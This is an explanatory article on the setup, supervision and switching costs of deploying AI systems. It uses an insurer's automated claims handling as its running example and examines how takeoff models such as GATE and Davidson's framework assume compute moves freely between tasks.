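# The Non-Compute Costs of AI Labour: Setup, Supervision and Moving Between Tasks

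## What an AI worker is and what it costs besides compute

The non-compute costs of AI labour are what an organisation spends, beyond computing power, to get useful work out of an AI system. Someone has to fit the system to the job, connect it to the organisation's records and software, check its output and correct its mistakes. Some of this work has to be repeated whenever the job changes. These costs matter to economists and forecasters who model an AI takeoff, the period when AI goes from doing a modest share of human work to doing nearly all of it. In their models, they usually assume free reallocation, meaning that the owners of computing power can switch it instantly and at no cost to any task AI is able to do. Under this assumption, the size of the AI workforce depends almost entirely on the number of chips.

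### Tasks, compute and workers

In economics, a task is a unit of work that produces output, and a job is a bundle of tasks. O*NET OnLine's *Claims Adjusters, Examiners, and Investigators*, a page in the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, lists nearly thirty tasks for insurance claims adjusters. They include checking the claim form to see whether the policy covers the loss, reviewing police reports, interviewing witnesses, entering payments and attending trials. An AI system might read claim forms very well but be no use at a trial, so economists who study automation analyse tasks rather than whole jobs.

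Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), who review this approach, describe production in every industry as a set of tasks that firms can assign to workers with different skills or to capital, such as machines and software. Automation means that capital takes over a task people used to do. Firms compare costs before making that change, so a company whose clerks' wages are low may leave the work with them for years after a machine could do it. The comparison also includes the cost of installing and supervising the machine.

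Building an AI model takes training compute, and running it takes runtime compute. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and economic growth from the research organisation Epoch AI, converts runtime compute into a number of "digital workers", or AI workers. It divides the compute assigned to a task by the compute needed to do as much of that task as one person does. If a task gets 1,000 units of compute and matching one clerk takes 2, there are 500 AI workers. Harder tasks take more compute per worker, so if the owner moves the same 1,000 units to a task where matching one person takes 20, the number of AI workers falls to 50.

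With real numbers, the division gives only a rough answer. *How Many Digital Workers Could OpenAI Deploy?* (Epoch AI, 2025) combines an estimate of the chips OpenAI had for running its GPT-5 model with usage statistics, and arrives at about 19 trillion tokens a day, where a token is a word or a piece of one. If people think at 380 words a minute for eight hours, one person's day is about 240,000 tokens, which gives some 80 million AI workers. A second method, based on how many tokens GPT-5 needs for software work that takes a person an hour, gives between 2.4 and 24 million. The combined estimate is 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

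The interval is too wide to serve as a headcount, and Epoch AI presents the figure as speculative. The model and the chips have also changed since then, so the method is now more useful than the number. Even a precise figure would only measure how much work the chips could sustain on tasks that the model can already do. It would not measure whether anyone has given these workers access to the systems they need.

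### From a rented model to a paid claim

Explaining an AI takeoff forecast in 2023, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten noted that "can automate" meant the AI was clever enough in theory to do the work. Companies would still have to fit it to specific tasks and supply the machinery. His example was plumbing, which an AI can't do without a robot body. Office work doesn't need a robot body, but companies would still have to adapt the AI to it.

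Suppose an insurer wants AI to handle claims for food that spoiled in a power cut. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* (2025) describes a similar real case, Project Nemo, which the company launched in Australia in July 2025 for such claims below 500 Australian dollars. The insurer in the example rents its model and pays the developer for the tokens that the model reads and writes. That price covers the compute. On the first morning, the model can read a claim form and give a sensible opinion on it, but no claims are paid.

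The model has no record of how this company decides claims, so someone from the claims department has to write down how long the power must have been off, what proof the customer must provide, what a freezer full of meat is worth, and which patterns look like fraud. Adjusters may carry much of this in their heads, which would make it slower to write down. Where written instructions fall short, the insurer can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on old claims and the decisions staff reached on them.

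The model also needs scaffolding, the software that feeds it each claim, keeps track of progress and passes results along. Project Nemo divides the work among seven AI agents, each with a narrow job. A planner agent starts the process and a security agent oversees it. Other agents confirm that the policy covers the loss, look for a weather event that matches the claim, check for signs of fraud and calculate the payout. An audit agent then summarises all these decisions for a member of staff.

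The agents need records to check a claim against. The policy database shows whether the customer is covered, weather data shows whether the storm happened, and payments go through another system. A human adjuster's computer already has access to much of this. O*NET OnLine lists claims-management programs, document archives and fraud-detection software among the tools adjusters use. For the AI, engineers have to build a connection to each system it needs and clean up conflicting data, such as different addresses for the same customer in two systems.

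An insurer that connects an AI to its systems must also decide what the AI is authorised to do, just as human adjusters pay claims "within designated authority level", in O*NET OnLine's wording. Allianz gave its agents no authority over payouts. A security officer helped to oversee the design of the governance process, so that work took at least one person's time.

Before launch, the insurer tests the system on old claims with known outcomes. It keeps these claims so that it can repeat the test after every change to the instructions. Reviewers need training, and customers need to know when software is deciding their claim. Allianz processed 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims fully automatically in 2025, and its *For People. For Pets. For Trust* (2026) mentions updated privacy notices and a human contact for anyone who wants one.

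When a claim arrives, the agents process it in less than five minutes, according to Allianz, and a person then makes the payment decision. Accepted output is work that passes its check and goes into use. A summary that the reviewer rejects uses just as much compute but does not help settle the claim. The reviewer will also miss some wrong decisions, and someone then has to recover the overpayment or answer the complaint, and find the instruction that caused the mistake.

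### Setup, supervision and switching costs

Everything up to the launch is setup cost, which the insurer pays once, before the AI can do this task in this organisation. The durable results of that work are integration assets: the connections, cleaned data, tests, written procedures and permissions. Supervision cost is spending on instructing, checking and correcting the AI while it works. Switching cost is the part of the setup cost that the insurer must pay again when it moves its AI workers to another task. Allianz names travel delays as one possible next use for its agents. For the insurer in the example, such a move might look like this:

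| What the insurer needs | Kind of cost | After a move to travel-delay claims |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules for deciding claims | Setup | Write new ones |
| Scaffolding | Setup | Keep most of it |
| Connections to policy and payment systems | Setup | Keep |
| Connection to weather records | Setup | Add flight records |
| Test set of old claims | Setup | Build a new one |
| Security approval and payment authority | Setup | Apply again |
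| A reviewer's decision on each claim | Supervision | Continue, with reviewers who know travel policies |
| Correction of errors | Supervision | Continue, probably with more errors at first |

The switching cost is made up of the setup rows that require new work. Travel-delay claims are similar to spoiled-food claims, so much of the setup would carry over, but a move to preparing tax returns would let the insurer reuse little beyond some of the scaffolding. A new policy wording can also create a switching cost, because it slightly changes the existing task.

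Costs also differ in how they change with output. Setup is a fixed cost, the same for ten claims as for a million. Runtime compute and review are per-output costs, which rise with every claim. If setup costs as much as reviewing 10,000 claims, an insurer with 1,000 claims a year spends ten times as much on setup as on its first year of review, while an insurer with a million claims a year spends only 1% as much. An insurer that doubles its AI workers on a task it has already set up pays little or nothing more for setup, but if a person checks every claim, the amount of reviewing doubles when output does.

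A sunk cost is one that the spender can't recover by stopping or changing course. Rented compute is hardly a sunk cost, because the insurer can stop paying and the developer can run the same chips for another customer. The cost of the rules and tests for spoiled food is mostly sunk, because they are of little use to anyone else. Once the insurer has paid for them, it should ignore that money and compare only future costs and gains. That comparison still tends to favour the old task, because only the new one needs more setup. Before the insurer has paid, the full setup cost counts, and doubt about how long the task will last is a reason to wait.

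Fixed costs are not always sunk. An insurer pays the same for a yearly software licence however many claims it handles, but it can avoid the next year's fee by not renewing.

### Money and time

Deployment lag is the time between AI being able to do a task and AI doing it in practice. The price of a deployment is a poor guide to how long the lag will be. A security approval might take an officer two hours of work but wait six weeks for a committee to sign it off, and spending more on engineers wouldn't make the committee meet sooner. The lag also depends on which steps can happen at the same time. An insurer can write its rules while engineers connect the AI to its systems, but it can't test the whole system until both are ready.

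In Allianz's Project Nemo, the AI agents process a claim in minutes. The customer waits between a few hours and a day, down from four days or more by Allianz's first account and around seven by its later one. The project went live in under 100 days, which an Allianz manager called "truly exceptional", but it covered only one type of small claim, and a human still decided on payment. More runtime compute would shorten only the agents' processing time.

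Some forecasters define AI capability in a way that allows time for deployment. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, counts AI as able to "readily" perform a task if organisations would find the necessary engineering and workflow changes profitable and could make them within a year if they prioritised the work. The "necessary deployment lag" is Davidson's term for the time an organisation needs when it hurries. The actual lag also includes the time before the organisation makes deployment a priority, and can be much longer.

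### What depends on the size of these costs

If setup, supervision and switching costs are small, AI labour can expand rapidly into any task as soon as AI can do it. Chip owners redirect their chips to the task, and the number of workers who start is the chips' compute divided by the compute each worker uses. If the costs are large, this calculation overstates how much AI labour is at work. Some chips stay on less valuable tasks because the integration assets are there, and others produce work faster than anyone can check it. The size of these costs may differ between tasks, and between two insurers for the same task.

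In takeoff models, investment buys compute, compute automates tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment, a loop that Epoch AI describes in its guide to GATE. Any steps needed between installing compute and getting accepted output slow that loop, so a takeoff would last longer than predicted from the growth in chips alone, unless AI can also do the setup and checking.

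## How takeoff models move compute between tasks

In Epoch AI's takeoff model, GATE, compute can move between tasks at no cost. This follows from just two short equations and one limit on total compute. A single imaginary decision-maker, whom economists call a social planner, runs the world economy to give people as much consumption as possible over time. At every moment, the planner decides how much output to invest and how much compute to spend on training. The planner divides the rest of the compute among the tasks that AI can do, and can change that division each time.

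### Compute, workers and output

The first equation is the division that turns compute into AI workers. For task number i,

N_i = C_i / R_i

where N_i is the number of AI workers, C_i is the runtime compute the planner gives to the task, and R_i is the runtime compute needed to match one person. All three belong to the same moment. The task's history does not enter, so a unit of compute that arrived today counts for as much as one that has been on the task for years.

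On a task that AI can do, AI workers add to human workers one for one. The second equation combines the work done on all tasks into a total, using what economists call a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function. For two tasks it is

T = (T_1^ρ + T_2^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where T_1 and T_2 are the amounts of work done on each. The parameter ρ (rho) sets how well extra work on one task makes up for missing work on the other. Epoch AI allows only values below zero, which make the tasks complements. An insurer with a thousand AI workers reading claims and nobody paying them settles no claims. The *GATE* paper gives a numerical example: with ρ at −0.5, unlimited labour on a third of all tasks would raise output only 2.25 times.

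The compute the planner uses for training and for all the tasks can't exceed the total available, and tasks that AI can't yet do get none. The planner can change this division from one day to the next without penalty.

The freedom to move compute between tasks matters a lot because the tasks are complements. Adding AI workers to an old task soon stops helping, and most of the gain comes from moving them to whatever is now in short supply. If tasks could easily replace each other, the planner could leave compute where it was and lose little.

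### An example with two tasks

Suppose there are 100 units of runtime compute and two tasks. Matching one person's output takes 1 unit on the first task and 4 on the second, and ρ is −1. At first AI can do only the first task, so all 100 units go to it. Then a better model can do the second task too. This example ignores human labour on both tasks to keep the arithmetic short.

| Compute on task 1 | Compute on task 2 | AI workers on task 1 | AI workers on task 2 | Combined output |
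|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 | 10 | 90 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 33.3 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| 20 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 10 |

With ρ at −1, output is 1 / (1/C_1 + 4/C_2). It is highest when C_2 is twice C_1, because moving compute in either direction would then lower it. This gives C_1 = 33.3 and C_2 = 66.7. Two thirds of all the compute therefore has to move to the second task as soon as that task becomes automatable, and in the model this move has no cost.

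The table also shows that moving the first 50 units of compute brings output to 90% of the maximum, and moving another 16.7 adds the remaining 10%. If moving each unit had a cost, the planner would stop short of the best split, but might lose little output by doing so. The loss would be much greater if the cost were high enough to keep nearly all the compute on the old task.

The result does not depend much on the choice of ρ. In general, the best amount of compute for a task is proportional to R_i raised to the power −ρ/(1−ρ). With GATE's default ρ of −0.65, the second task in the example gets 63% of the compute. Over the range users can choose, from −0.2 to −5, it gets between 56% and 76%.

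In the full model, the newest tasks are also the most demanding. By default, R_i rises by nine orders of magnitude, or a factor of a billion, from the easiest task to the hardest. To solve the model, Epoch AI cuts this range into 20 steps when it assigns AI workers. Each step then needs about 2.8 times as much compute per worker as the one before, and the formula gives it about 1.5 times as much compute. Once AI can do a good number of the steps, the newest one should receive about a third of all runtime compute. (This again ignores human labour, and assumes that the largest model has had enough training for every step.)

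Not all of that third has to come from older tasks, because total runtime compute is growing. If it increases by half while AI is learning to do the new step, the added chips can supply the whole third and the existing chips can stay on their tasks. When chip production is fast, much of the "moving" may therefore consist of sending new chips to new tasks. This avoids taking AI workers away from work they are already set up for, but the new task still requires setup, which GATE also leaves out.

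Compute can move even when AI learns no new task, because R_i changes over time. A model with too little training for a task can sometimes compensate by using more compute each time it runs. At the default settings, a tenfold shortfall in training raises the runtime requirement a hundredfold. The requirement falls as larger models arrive. If R_2 in the example fell from 4 to 1, the best split would become 50 and 50, and 16.7 units would move back to the first task.

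Epoch AI also assumes that the newest model does every automated task, and expects this assumption to make very little difference to the results. For the insurer, it would mean replacing the model behind the claims system whenever the developer released a better one. The insurer would have to repeat its tests on old claims each time, even though the task had not changed.

### The frictions GATE does have

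GATE is not a frictionless model. Building up compute quickly is very expensive in it, because chip factories take a long time to build: between 1.6 and 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, according to the construction data that Epoch AI cites. The model turns this into an adjustment cost. If x is the compute added in a year, as a share of the compute that already exists, then at the default settings the planner pays

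((1 + 2x)^4 − 1) / 8x

times the ordinary price. Adding 10% in a year costs about a third more than the ordinary price, adding 50% costs 3.75 times as much, and adding 100% costs ten times as much. For buildings and machines, the extra cost rises only with the square of investment, so adding 100% in a year costs 1.5 times the ordinary price.

A planner who wants twice as many chips this year pays ten times the usual price for the new ones, but can move every existing chip to a different task for free.

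Other frictions also affect the quantity of compute. By default, 30% of the compute stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year, and heat from chips limits how much compute the world can use. Two optional settings make the planner underestimate the returns to research, or leave the planner unsure whether AI will ever automate every task. Both affect how much the planner invests, but not how easily existing chips can move between tasks.

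GATE has a setting for how human workers move between tasks. By default, when AI takes over a task, the people who did it move at once to the remaining tasks. In the alternative, each person is born with skills for one task and can never do another. Epoch AI regards the first as a rather aggressive assumption about growth and the second as extremely conservative, and would like to add cases in between. GATE has no equivalent setting for compute, which always moves as freely as people do in the default.

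The no-mobility setting for human labour would be too strict if applied unchanged to AI, because a chip that runs a claims model today can load a model for tax returns tomorrow. A more realistic setting would differ from both human settings by letting the chip move freely but requiring new integration assets for the new task.

### Davidson's definition and his simulation

The Full Takeoff Model, which Davidson built for his 2023 forecast, accounts for part of the setup cost before the simulation starts, by defining which tasks AI can "readily" do. A task qualifies only if setting AI up to do it would be profitable and would take no more than a year if made a priority. His full *Takeoff speeds report* therefore excludes tasks that AI could do "in principle", but only after people had done a lot of work to restructure workflows and prepare suitable inputs.

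AI can readily automate a task only when there is also enough runtime compute for AI to do more of it than people did before. In the report's example, if people write a billion emails a day, AI must be able to write more than a billion equally useful ones.

The definition of an automatable task limits how long setup can take, but once a task meets the conditions, the simulation includes no deployment lag or setup cost. Suppose the same new model could do two tasks, one needing 11 months of integration work and the other 14. The first counts as automatable straight away, so AI starts adding to output 11 months too early. The second doesn't count until better AI or tools cut the work to under a year.

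Davidson lists the missing lag among the model's limitations. He says it probably makes the model's growth rates for world output too high, and he lengthens his own forecast somewhat to allow for it. He expects shorter lags in AI research and chip production than elsewhere, because neither deals directly with customers, so they would face fewer regulations and less public distrust. The model also lets human workers move without delay when AI takes over their tasks. Davidson thinks this assumption matters most if AI takes over whole jobs, since people who lose only part of a job can spend more time on the rest.

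The definition can also make the takeoff look shorter. Davidson measures takeoff from the point where AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to the point where it could automate all of them. Companies may find it hard to fit AI into part of a job while people do the rest. If so, a weak AI system won't reach the 20% mark, and by the time a stronger one does, it may be close to doing everything. The takeoff then starts later and has a smaller gap to cross. In Davidson's simplest calculation, which leaves out any help from AI in research, a gap of four orders of magnitude in training compute takes about eight years to cross, and a gap of two takes two to three years.

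Epoch AI's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* describes three CES production functions, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each takes amounts of capital, labour and compute, a level of automation and a general productivity factor. These inputs don't include which tasks the compute was doing in the previous step, so the functions cannot calculate a switching cost.

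Compute does move gradually between the three areas. In Davidson's simulation, investors "wake up" to the value of AI when it could readily automate about 6% of tasks. The share of the world's compute used to run AI on software research then rises quickly to a cap of about 20%. Davidson chose this pace as a guess about investment, and it doesn't depend on how difficult it is for a company to set up AI.

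### If compute is plentiful

Davidson says in a footnote that runtime compute "is rarely a bottleneck to automation," because training a very capable model takes so much compute that the same chips can then run an enormous number of copies. By his best guesses, the world could run about 10 trillion human-level AI systems by the time it trained the first one.

If that is right, finding the best division of compute between tasks hardly matters at first, because every task can have as many AI workers as it has people. Other inputs would then limit growth. In GATE, the world's labour force is 3.6 billion people. If each of 10 trillion AI workers needed one minute of human attention a day, each person in that labour force would have to provide about 46 hours of attention a day. Most of the AI workers would have to work unsupervised, be supervised by other AI, or stay switched off.

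The *Takeoff speeds report* ignores the cost of running AI on a task, on the grounds that chips with the computing power of a human brain already rented for about $10 an hour. That price covers only the chips. If a reviewer who earns $40 an hour spends 15 minutes checking each hour of AI work, the review adds $10 and doubles the cost. The review still costs $10 when chips get cheaper.

However, the 10 trillion depends on Davidson's guess about training compute, which looks high. His median estimate is that training an AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms. GATE puts the largest training run at the start of 2025 at 5 × 10^25 operations, about ten orders of magnitude less, without counting better algorithms. If AI can learn to do most work with much less training than Davidson guessed, it will arrive when there are far fewer chips to run it. Davidson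 acknowledges that at the low end, below 10^28 operations, there might not be enough copies of the AI to speed up AI research much.

Even in his main scenario, the footnote is only about whether there is enough compute to replace the people who now do a task. The full report calls the supply of chips the key bottleneck on the total number of AI workers the world will run, because demand could push up chip prices once AI is adding trillions of dollars to the economy.

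When compute is plentiful, non-compute costs limit how many AI workers can do useful work. When compute is scarce, each AI worker is more valuable, so companies have more reason to pay for setup. But they also lose more when a chip stays on a less useful task because it is already set up there.

### The same assumption in growth economics

Free reallocation also appears in an earlier model by Aghion, Jones and Jones, which the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* lists as one of its sources. In their *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2018), capital does the automated tasks and people do the others. Capital is equally good at every automated task, so the economy spreads it evenly over all of them. If the automated share of tasks rises from 20% to 25%, a fifth of all capital has to move to the new tasks, and the model assumes this move costs nothing.

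*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by how much computation they require, and automation starts with those that require the least. One unit of capital does the same amount of work on any task it can do, so here too the economy spreads capital evenly. When capital is scarce, people still do some tasks that machines could do. GATE ranks tasks similarly, but its harder tasks need more compute per worker, so its planner divides compute unevenly.

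None of these four models includes a cost for moving capital or compute from one automated task to another. For Aghion, Jones and Jones, and for Korinek and Suh, "capital" includes ordinary machines, so taken literally, the assumption would let a company turn a loom into a delivery van. Growth economists accept this because they study decades, over which companies replace worn-out machines with different ones. The assumption fits compute much better, since the same chip can run many different AI models. But a takeoff may last only a few years, and the four models still leave out whatever the company has to build around the chip.

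### Why modellers leave the cost out

The main reason is simplicity. To solve GATE, a computer searches for the best plan over about 160 years, with five choices in each year, or 800 in all. The search doesn't need to cover how runtime compute is divided between tasks, because once the planner has fixed the total, a formula gives the best amount for each task, as in the two-task example.

That formula would no longer work if there were a switching cost. The planner would have to know where the compute was last year and guess how long it would be worth keeping on each task. With 20 groups of tasks, that could add as many as 3,200 choices to the 800. Epoch AI leaves out partial mobility of human workers for a similar reason, because it would tie today's decisions about where people work to later decisions about investment in AI. It does not discuss the same problem for compute. Its long list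 of limitations includes data, retraining, regulation and competition between AI companies, but not the cost of putting compute on a new task.

Epoch AI also presents the planner's solution as a benchmark for an economy with as few market frictions as possible, and free reallocation suits that purpose. Such a benchmark can be useful even if it isn't fully realistic, as long as readers don't take its dates as a forecast of how quickly companies will put AI to work.

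Ignoring short delays may do little harm. GATE uses one-year time steps, so a two-week move would hardly affect its results. Even the setup of Allianz's Project Nemo, which took under 100 days, would fill little more than a quarter of a step. The error grows if moves take most of a year, or if companies have to make many of them one after another because the same few people do the setup. Even a quick move can still be expensive.

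The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the paper for Epoch AI, praised the model and recommended publication. He called its assumptions about adjustment costs and the cost of running different models "controversial", and asked for a better explanation of the adjustment cost on capital. He also criticised the fixed value of ρ, because the way people and AI work together is likely to change as AI improves. He did not discuss moving compute between tasks.

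Golub's one real disagreement is with Epoch AI's description of AI as labour that an economy can accumulate, as it accumulates machines. He replies that the workers don't accumulate, because companies switch copies of an AI model on and off as they need them. Instead, the economy accumulates the ideas, software and specialised equipment that let the copies run. Golub does not take the point further, but an insurer's connections, tests and written rules would be part of such a stock, and many of them would be useful for only one task. A takeoff model based on this idea would need a separate stock for each task, and a copy switched on where that stock was missing would do little useful work.

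A user can approximate some of the missing costs by changing GATE's settings. Doubling R_i, which halves the number of AI workers, would represent a second AI system that checks every piece of work and uses as much compute as the first. A user could also raise the amount of training compute at which AI takes over a task, which would delay automation much as Davidson's "readily" does. Neither change can represent staff time that a company spends once per task before the first AI worker produces anything.

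## Fitting a model to a task: fine-tuning, scaffolding and tests

Fitting the AI model to its task is the first use of staff time that GATE leaves out. At the insurer with the spoiled-food claims, staff start by writing a specification and end by repeatedly testing the finished system.

### From a specification to a working system

The specification sets out which claims the AI handles, what it produces for each one, and when it must hand over to a person. Writing it takes time from experienced adjusters and from a manager who can settle their disagreements. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams whose agents were in production or on trial, and surveyed the builders of 86 such systems. Sixteen of the 20 teams had laid out the sequence of steps in advance, which required someone to know the order and write it down. For example, one agent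 that helps clinicians get insurance approval always looks up the coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then looks for risks.

Next, the insurer needs examples. Its archive may show what an adjuster paid on each claim but not why, so staff have to go through old files and label them. Two of Pan's teams spent months collecting and labelling data because they worked in regulated fields with no public data.

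An agent also needs prompts and written procedures, because it doesn't learn on the job as a new employee would. *Learning by Doing* (2026) points out that each run starts from the same model and prompt, so a success doesn't improve later runs unless a person or software records how it was done. People still do most of this writing. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 34% of deployed agents had entirely hand-written prompts, and another 45% had prompts that people drafted with help from a language model. Only 9% used software that improves prompts automatically. About half the prompts were under 500 tokens, but some ran to more than 10,000, usually because the agent dealt with outside clients and needed many rules about what not to do.

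Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, measured how much written procedures help agents. They tested "skills", which are folders of instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference files, that an agent can open when it needs them. They ran 87 tasks from eight fields with and without a suitable skill, on 18 combinations of model and scaffolding. With skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by 4 to 26 percentage points. *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026), a smaller test on 30 of these tasks, also found higher pass rates with a skill for both models it covered.

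The gains in *SkillsBench* were largest in natural science (29 points) and smaller in office work (13) and software engineering (12). Li, Liu and colleagues think this is because models have seen less about specialised scientific procedures in training. On 13 of the 87 tasks the skill made results worse, for instance by making the agent follow a heavy procedure when its own simpler method would have worked. Agents that wrote their own skills did 8 to 12 points worse than with no skills. Compact skills added 19 points, while the most comprehensive ones added less than 1. The insurer is mostly paying for the judgement of someone who knows which few details the model will get wrong, and a clerk told to "document everything" might produce something nearly useless.

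Engineers build the scaffolding. Among the survey respondents, 61% used a ready-made framework, but 17 of the 20 teams Pan and colleagues interviewed had written their own. They wanted software that fitted their existing systems, and some had security rules against outside libraries. Scaffolding affects results even when the model and the written procedures stay the same. In *SkillsBench*, Claude Opus 4.7 with skills passed 61% of tasks in one general-purpose scaffold and 53% in another.

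### Fine-tuning and training environments

Fine-tuning uses labelled examples, training compute and the time of machine-learning engineers. Of the 20 teams in the interviews, 14 used models as the developer supplied them. Five fine-tuned on examples, and three of those did so only for some large clients. One team, which works on scientific discovery, used reinforcement learning, where a model practises a task and training makes successful behaviour more likely.

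Two teams told Pan and colleagues that the standard model was already good enough. Others objected to the effort of fine-tuning and to having to repeat it each time the underlying model changed. Speed was one reason to fine-tune, and three of the four teams with strict limits on response time did so. The figure of 14 out of 20 teams is only a rough guide to how common prompting alone is, because Pan and colleagues found their first teams through their own professional contacts and did all the interviews in 2025, when teams were using that year's models.

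Reinforcement learning adds the cost of building an environment for the model to practise in. For the insurer's task, someone would have to build a copy of the policy database and the payment system, fill it with realistic claims, and write a program that scores each attempt. A mistake in the scoring program would train the model to do the wrong thing.

*SkillsBench* gives some idea of the labour involved, because each of its tasks has similar parts: a sealed computing environment, instructions, a reference solution and an automatic test. Li, Liu and colleagues got 87 tasks from 400 submissions by 142 people. Each submission had to pass four automatic checks, and those that passed got at least one half-hour review by a person. If each submission took a specialist one day, at $800 a day (both invented figures), the 87 usable tasks would have cost about $3,700 each, before counting reviewers'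 time. A company training a model would probably need more tasks than a benchmark does. A model developer can spread that expense over all its customers, but a single insurer cannot.

### Testing, and testing again

For its test set, the insurer sets aside some labelled claims that nobody used while writing the prompts. Adjusters have to agree on the right answer for each claim, and engineers have to write software that runs the system on all of them and compares the results with those answers.

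In 15 of the 20 interviews, the team had no formal test set and relied on expert opinion, user feedback, or trying two versions on live users. Four of the other five assembled one from material they already had, such as logs and support tickets, and one had experts label everything from scratch. Skipping the test set makes setup cheaper, but the checking then happens during daily operation, where its cost rises with every claim. It may also happen late, as with one of Pan's teams, which works on insurance and learns of some mistakes only after money has been lost or a patient's approval has been delayed.

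When the developer releases a better model, the insurer may not gain immediately from switching to it. Pan and colleagues found that prompts, scaffolding and tests all become fitted to a particular model's behaviour, and that a newer model can break them. One team kept old models running beside the new ones for this reason. A company that fine-tuned its old model also has to fine-tune the new one. Companies that want to avoid these costs will run older models for longer.

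### The break-even volume

Suppose fitting a model to spoiled-food claims takes the following work, at $500 a day for an adjuster and $1,000 a day for an engineer. The figures are invented and leave out connections, permissions and fine-tuning.

| Work | Who does it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Specify the task and write the rules | Adjusters, 40 days | $20,000 |
| Collect and label old claims | Adjusters, 40 days | $20,000 |
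| Write and revise prompts | Adjusters, 20 days; engineers, 20 days | $30,000 |
| Build the scaffolding | Engineers, 50 days | $50,000 |
| Build the test set and run the tests | Adjusters, 20 days; engineers, 20 days | $30,000 |
| Total | | $150,000 |

If a person's work on a claim costs $20, and the AI's compute and the review of its output cost $5, each claim saves $15. The break-even volume is the setup cost divided by the saving per output:

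$150,000 / $15 = 10,000 claims

An insurer with 100,000 such claims a year recovers its money in about five weeks. One with 1,000 a year needs ten years, and by then both the policy wording and the model will have changed.

Repeated testing makes this worse for small users. Suppose a new model arrives once a year and the insurer repeats the testing in the last row of the table, at $30,000 each time. It then needs 2,000 claims a year just to cover the retest. An insurer with 1,500 claims a year would lose money on every upgrade and never recover the original $150,000.

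Several insurers could also share one setup, most likely by buying it from a software company. If ten firms could share everything in the table, each would pay $15,000 and break even at 1,000 claims. But each insurer has its own rules and old claims, so the first two rows, which total $40,000, would probably not be shared.

| Firms sharing the setup | Break-even claims per firm, everything shared | Break-even claims per firm, $40,000 private |
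|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 3,400 |
| 100 | 100 | 2,740 |

However many firms join, the last column can't fall below $40,000 / $15, or about 2,670 claims. Sharing removes most of the cost of generic software but doesn't reduce the cost of finding out how a particular company does things. Public skills, of which *SkillsBench* counted about 2 million including some duplicates, can also reduce the cost of generic software. A public skill might explain how to check a weather record, but it won't contain this insurer's limit for a freezer full of meat.

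### An estimate for computer vision

Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, have done this kind of calculation for much of the US economy. They are a different group from the one behind *SkillsBench*, mostly at MIT and IBM, and they study computer vision, meaning AI that classifies images. In their model a firm takes an existing vision model, fine-tunes it for one task, and chooses how accurate to make it. The cost is

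K = c_F + c_D·D + c_T·M·T + c_I·I

where D is the number of training images, M the size of the model, T the number of training steps and I the computing time spent running the finished system. The c's are prices, except for c_F, which is a fixed cost for engineering. The first three terms are fixed costs, and only the last one grows with use.

The fixed engineering cost is about $3.49 million over five years, with $2.14 million to build the system and $295,000 a year to maintain it. These numbers are adjusted for inflation and come from a single IBM project, which forecast a time series rather than classifying images. The other assumptions are demanding. Eight people label every image, and the firm replaces its whole data set six times a year, so it collects the data 31 times over five years. It runs 1,000 rounds of training before launch and then retrains six times a year.

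Improving accuracy gets more expensive as accuracy rises, because extra data, training and model size each bring diminishing returns. Li and colleagues measured this by fine-tuning a vision model in 80 different settings. For a task with two possible answers, they found that the part of the error due to too little training is roughly proportional to the number of training steps to the power −0.4. Halving that part therefore takes 2^(1/0.4), or nearly six, times as many steps. Each further halving multiplies the steps by the same factor but removes only half as much error as the one before.

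The savings in labour don't accelerate to match. Li and colleagues measure a task by its uncertainty, or entropy: how far a worker is from knowing the answer before looking at the image. They assume that a person's working time is proportional to the uncertainty the person has to remove. The share of labour that AI saves is then

r = (H_task − H_AI) / (H_task − H_req)

where H_task is the uncertainty at the start, H_AI is what remains after the AI has done its part, and H_req is what remains when a competent worker has finished. If these are 0.69, 0.25 and 0.10, the AI saves about three quarters of the labour and a person does the rest. At r = 1 the AI does everything.

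Together, these two relationships often make it cheapest to stop improving a system before it can do all the work. In one comparison from the paper, a small system saves 80% of the labour on a task with two possible answers, while a system with four times the images and a hundred times the training compute saves 91%. On a task with 500 possible answers, such as identifying animal species, the same expansion raises the saving from 35% to 75%, which is a much larger gain but still leaves a quarter of the work to people.

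To apply the model, Li and colleagues used 420 vision tasks from the O*NET database, along with wages and firm sizes. In a 2023 survey, 3,778 people estimated how often workers typically make mistakes on each task, and the model uses that error rate as the standard AI has to meet. The respondents, whom the paper calls domain experts, were members of an online survey panel who had at least two years' work experience and said they knew the occupation. Each task got about ten answers on average. GPT-4o estimated how many separate judgements each task involves, and five researchers checked its estimates.

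If every firm builds its own systems, automation is worthwhile for only 10.8% of the pay that goes to vision tasks (2.4% through full automation and 8.4% through partial automation). More than 99.99% of firms automate nothing, and a rough calculation shows why. If a task fills 5% of the time of workers who each cost $100,000 a year, saving all of that time would be worth $25,000 per worker over five years. The firm would need about 140 such workers to cover the engineering cost.

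The 10.8% rises to 96.7% if all firms in an industry group share one system for each task, and to 99.6% if the whole economy does. Even the 99.6% is less than 4% of all US pay, because most work isn't visual.

The paper's main message, that partial automation is often the best long-run outcome, depends on firms not sharing systems. People keep part of the work mainly when each firm has to pay for its own system. When the whole economy shares each system, full automation covers 95.8% of vision pay. The jump to 96.7% depends on sharing being free, because the model leaves out the cost of adapting a shared system to each firm, like the $40,000 in the example above. With such a cost, the true share would lie somewhere between 10.8% and 96.7%, and the model can't narrow that range.

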